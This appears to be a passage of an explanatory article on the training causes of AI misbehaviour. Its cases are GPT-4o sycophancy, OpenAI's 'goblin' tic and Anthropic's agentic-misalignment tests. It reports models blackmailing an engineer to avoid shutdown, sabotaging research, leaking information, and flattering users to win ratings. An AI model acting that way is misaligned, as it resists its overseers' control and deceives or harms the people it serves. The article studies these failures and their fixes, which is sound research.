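(1 − v) · 1 − v · 3 = 1 − 4v

Each new signal with a share of 15% lowers the candid reply's lead by 0.6, so the effects of two such signals on the reward add up. One signal cuts the lead from 1 to 0.4, so training still favours candour. Training favours flattery only with both signals, which bring the lead to −0.2.

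OpenAI's tests don't show that the sycophancy came from several changes interacting. None of its pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so a change could have looked beneficial while making the model more sycophantic. One change might even have caused nearly all of the increase. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, but it judged the results partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to get good ratings by flattering users would have done well on that test.

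Withdrawing the update is good evidence that something in it was responsible, but it reversed every change at once. A factorial experiment on the three named changes would separate their effects and show whether they interacted. With five seeds per combination, the experiment would take 40 post-training runs, all starting from the same pre-trained model. A further version could reduce the weight of the main reward without adding user ratings, to test whether weakening that reward is enough to produce the behaviour.

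These experiments would explain why the update was more sycophantic than the previous version, but not why language models are sycophantic at all. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories of open models. In their test, the assistant has judged an action "wrong" or "acceptable", and they measured how much more often the model changed that verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. Most models already showed this effect before post-training, which raised or lowered the average, typically by about 11 percentage points.

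In OLMo-3 7B, the measure rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps after training data containing instructions were introduced. Apertus 8B's pre-training data also included instruction-style text, but its score stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27. Instruction data may therefore have caused OLMo's rise, but such data do not always have this effect during pre-training.

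The stage that matters also depends on what researchers want to explain. Pre-training behaviour predicted little about which scenarios made the released model give way under pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, Huang and Cai first accounted for the model's answers without pressure. Using its own checkpoint after preference training then removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a sibling trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. Even if a tendency predates post-training, a developer may still need to examine post-training to find out when the model will show it.

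### Where the goblins came from

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. OpenAI reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The researcher had picked the words after noticing them, so the rise could have been a coincidence, but a larger rise with GPT-5.4 made that unlikely.

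OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per response was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with this personality as without it. The difference could come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The Nerdy prompt told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, which OpenAI says partly explained the quirkiness. People who chose the personality may also have talked more about fantasy games. OpenAI could separate the prompt from the training by giving the same questions to checkpoints from before and after the personality training, with and without the prompt. This would not require any new training.

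OpenAI also argued that if the habit were simply an internet trend, it would have spread more evenly. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, the blogger andreea replies that internet culture may still have provided the vocabulary. The uneven spread is evidence that internet culture was not the only cause, but it is compatible with a reward that favoured words the model had already learned from the internet.

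OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with these words higher. Differences between tasks can't explain this result because the compared replies were to the same task. But replies with goblins may also contain more jokes, and the reward may have favoured the jokes. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the reply again would test this. The percentage also doesn't show how much higher the replies with creature words scored.

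The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, they might have risen from 2% to 6% of replies with it and from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from replies with the prompt to replies without it. This is plausible because the same weights produce both, but another reward or dataset could have increased goblin mentions everywhere. To rule this out, OpenAI could continue training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without.

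The habit could also spread from one model to the next when OpenAI used a model's replies as fine-tuning data. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even outside that personality. The Nerdy prompt can't explain this further rise, but the reused replies might. The Nerdy reward might also have contributed, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI does not say whether the reward was still part of that training.

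In March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, which is good evidence that the personality's prompt mattered. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the data. It also told GPT-5.5 not to mention creatures in Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If a later model rarely mentions goblins, that will not show whether removing the reward or filtering the data would have been enough alone, or whether both were necessary.

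### Why Claude blackmailed in tests

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described a simulation in which an AI system learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. The Next Web (2026) gives the same rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Since models from five developers behaved this way, a mistake specific to Anthropic's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

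Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations for Claude's behaviour in the blackmail test. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the blackmail. The blackmail might have been a side effect of other training, such as training for capabilities. Or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pre-training. They consider the third explanation largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the test required the model to act on its own and use tools. They suggest that Claude treated the test as a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction.

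Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post about the same research, attributes the blackmail to the pre-trained model and to post-training that failed to discourage it. If this explanation is right, the blackmail had two training causes, and changing either the text the model learned it from or the post-training could have prevented it.

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often under a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved quite often under its own name, and the test does not show what caused this.

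Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained without the stories. With a larger collection of documents, which also covered the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Training on documents like those in pre-training can therefore change this behaviour. That doesn't prove that pre-training caused the misbehaviour, because the stories could be counteracting a tendency that arose elsewhere. Stories of the same length without AIs would be a useful control, and the team says it is unsure what the stories need to contain.

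To test whether post-training encouraged the misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model. They report that the misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. This is evidence against the first explanation, since accidental rewards for such behaviour should have raised the rate. They count it against the second explanation as well, but they used only tasks that target harmlessness, so they can't tell from this run whether reinforcement learning on capability tasks has harmful side effects. To find out, they could compare runs with and without capability tasks, the kind of experiment they describe as part of their usual procedure.

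In their most direct test of the gap in safety training, the developers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing safety tasks. The users' requests stayed the same, and the model never needed the tools. Behaviour on the blackmail test and two similar ones improved slightly but significantly faster than with the original tasks, so the lack of variety seems to have contributed. But the developers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result does not show which of them helped.

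### Independent tests of the explanation

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training on text about AI affects a model's behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between two actions in a series of scenarios. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

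| Training text | Scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

These results support the claim that pre-training text can influence how a model behaves when it takes the role of an AI. After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one, so the effect of those documents apparently depended on the later training.

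The experiment also does not closely match Claude's blackmail. The models chose between two written answers instead of acting on their own, and the filter removed favourable text about AI along with unfavourable text. The error bars show variation between prompt formats, not training seeds. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so running all four with five seeds each would take about 400,000.

Another experiment makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on artificial transcripts of tool use and gave it scenarios from Anthropic's tests. The fine-tuned models leaked information significantly more often than the original, and filtering the training data did not meaningfully help. Blackmail rates stayed below 3%, and the differences were noisy. Post-training on tool use can therefore increase some kinds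 of misbehaviour. The experiment can't show that this happened in Claude, but it is a reason to test capability training before ruling it out as a cause.

### When fixing one cause is enough

OpenAI says that the goblin investigation gave it tools to fix behaviour problems "at their root", and Kutasov and colleagues begin their standard procedure by looking for a root cause. This makes practical sense because removing one necessary cause is enough to stop a behaviour. Developers can sometimes fix a problem with even less knowledge. OpenAI stopped the GPT-4o sycophancy by withdrawing the whole update before it knew which changes were responsible. It would need to know more to decide which changes it could safely reuse.

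The earliest cause may not be the best one to remove. Removing the Nerdy reward, for example, could not remove the goblins already in the fine-tuning data, so OpenAI also had to filter that data. A developer can also fix a problem at a later stage than the one that caused it. Even if Claude's tendency to blackmail came from pre-training, Anthropic did not have to repeat pre-training to reduce it.

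The effect depended on what the later training taught. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations like those in the tests. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. The team might have wrongly concluded that post-training could do little about the problem if it had stopped after the first attempt.

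A fix can also work on one test without solving the broader problem. Anthropic reports that training on scenarios like the blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The training had removed something that the blackmail depended on but the other misbehaviour did not.

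Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic had changed its documents, chat data and reinforcement learning tasks by the time it released Opus 4.5, so that model's score can't show which change was necessary. Newer models' pre-training data may also have included descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the scenario.
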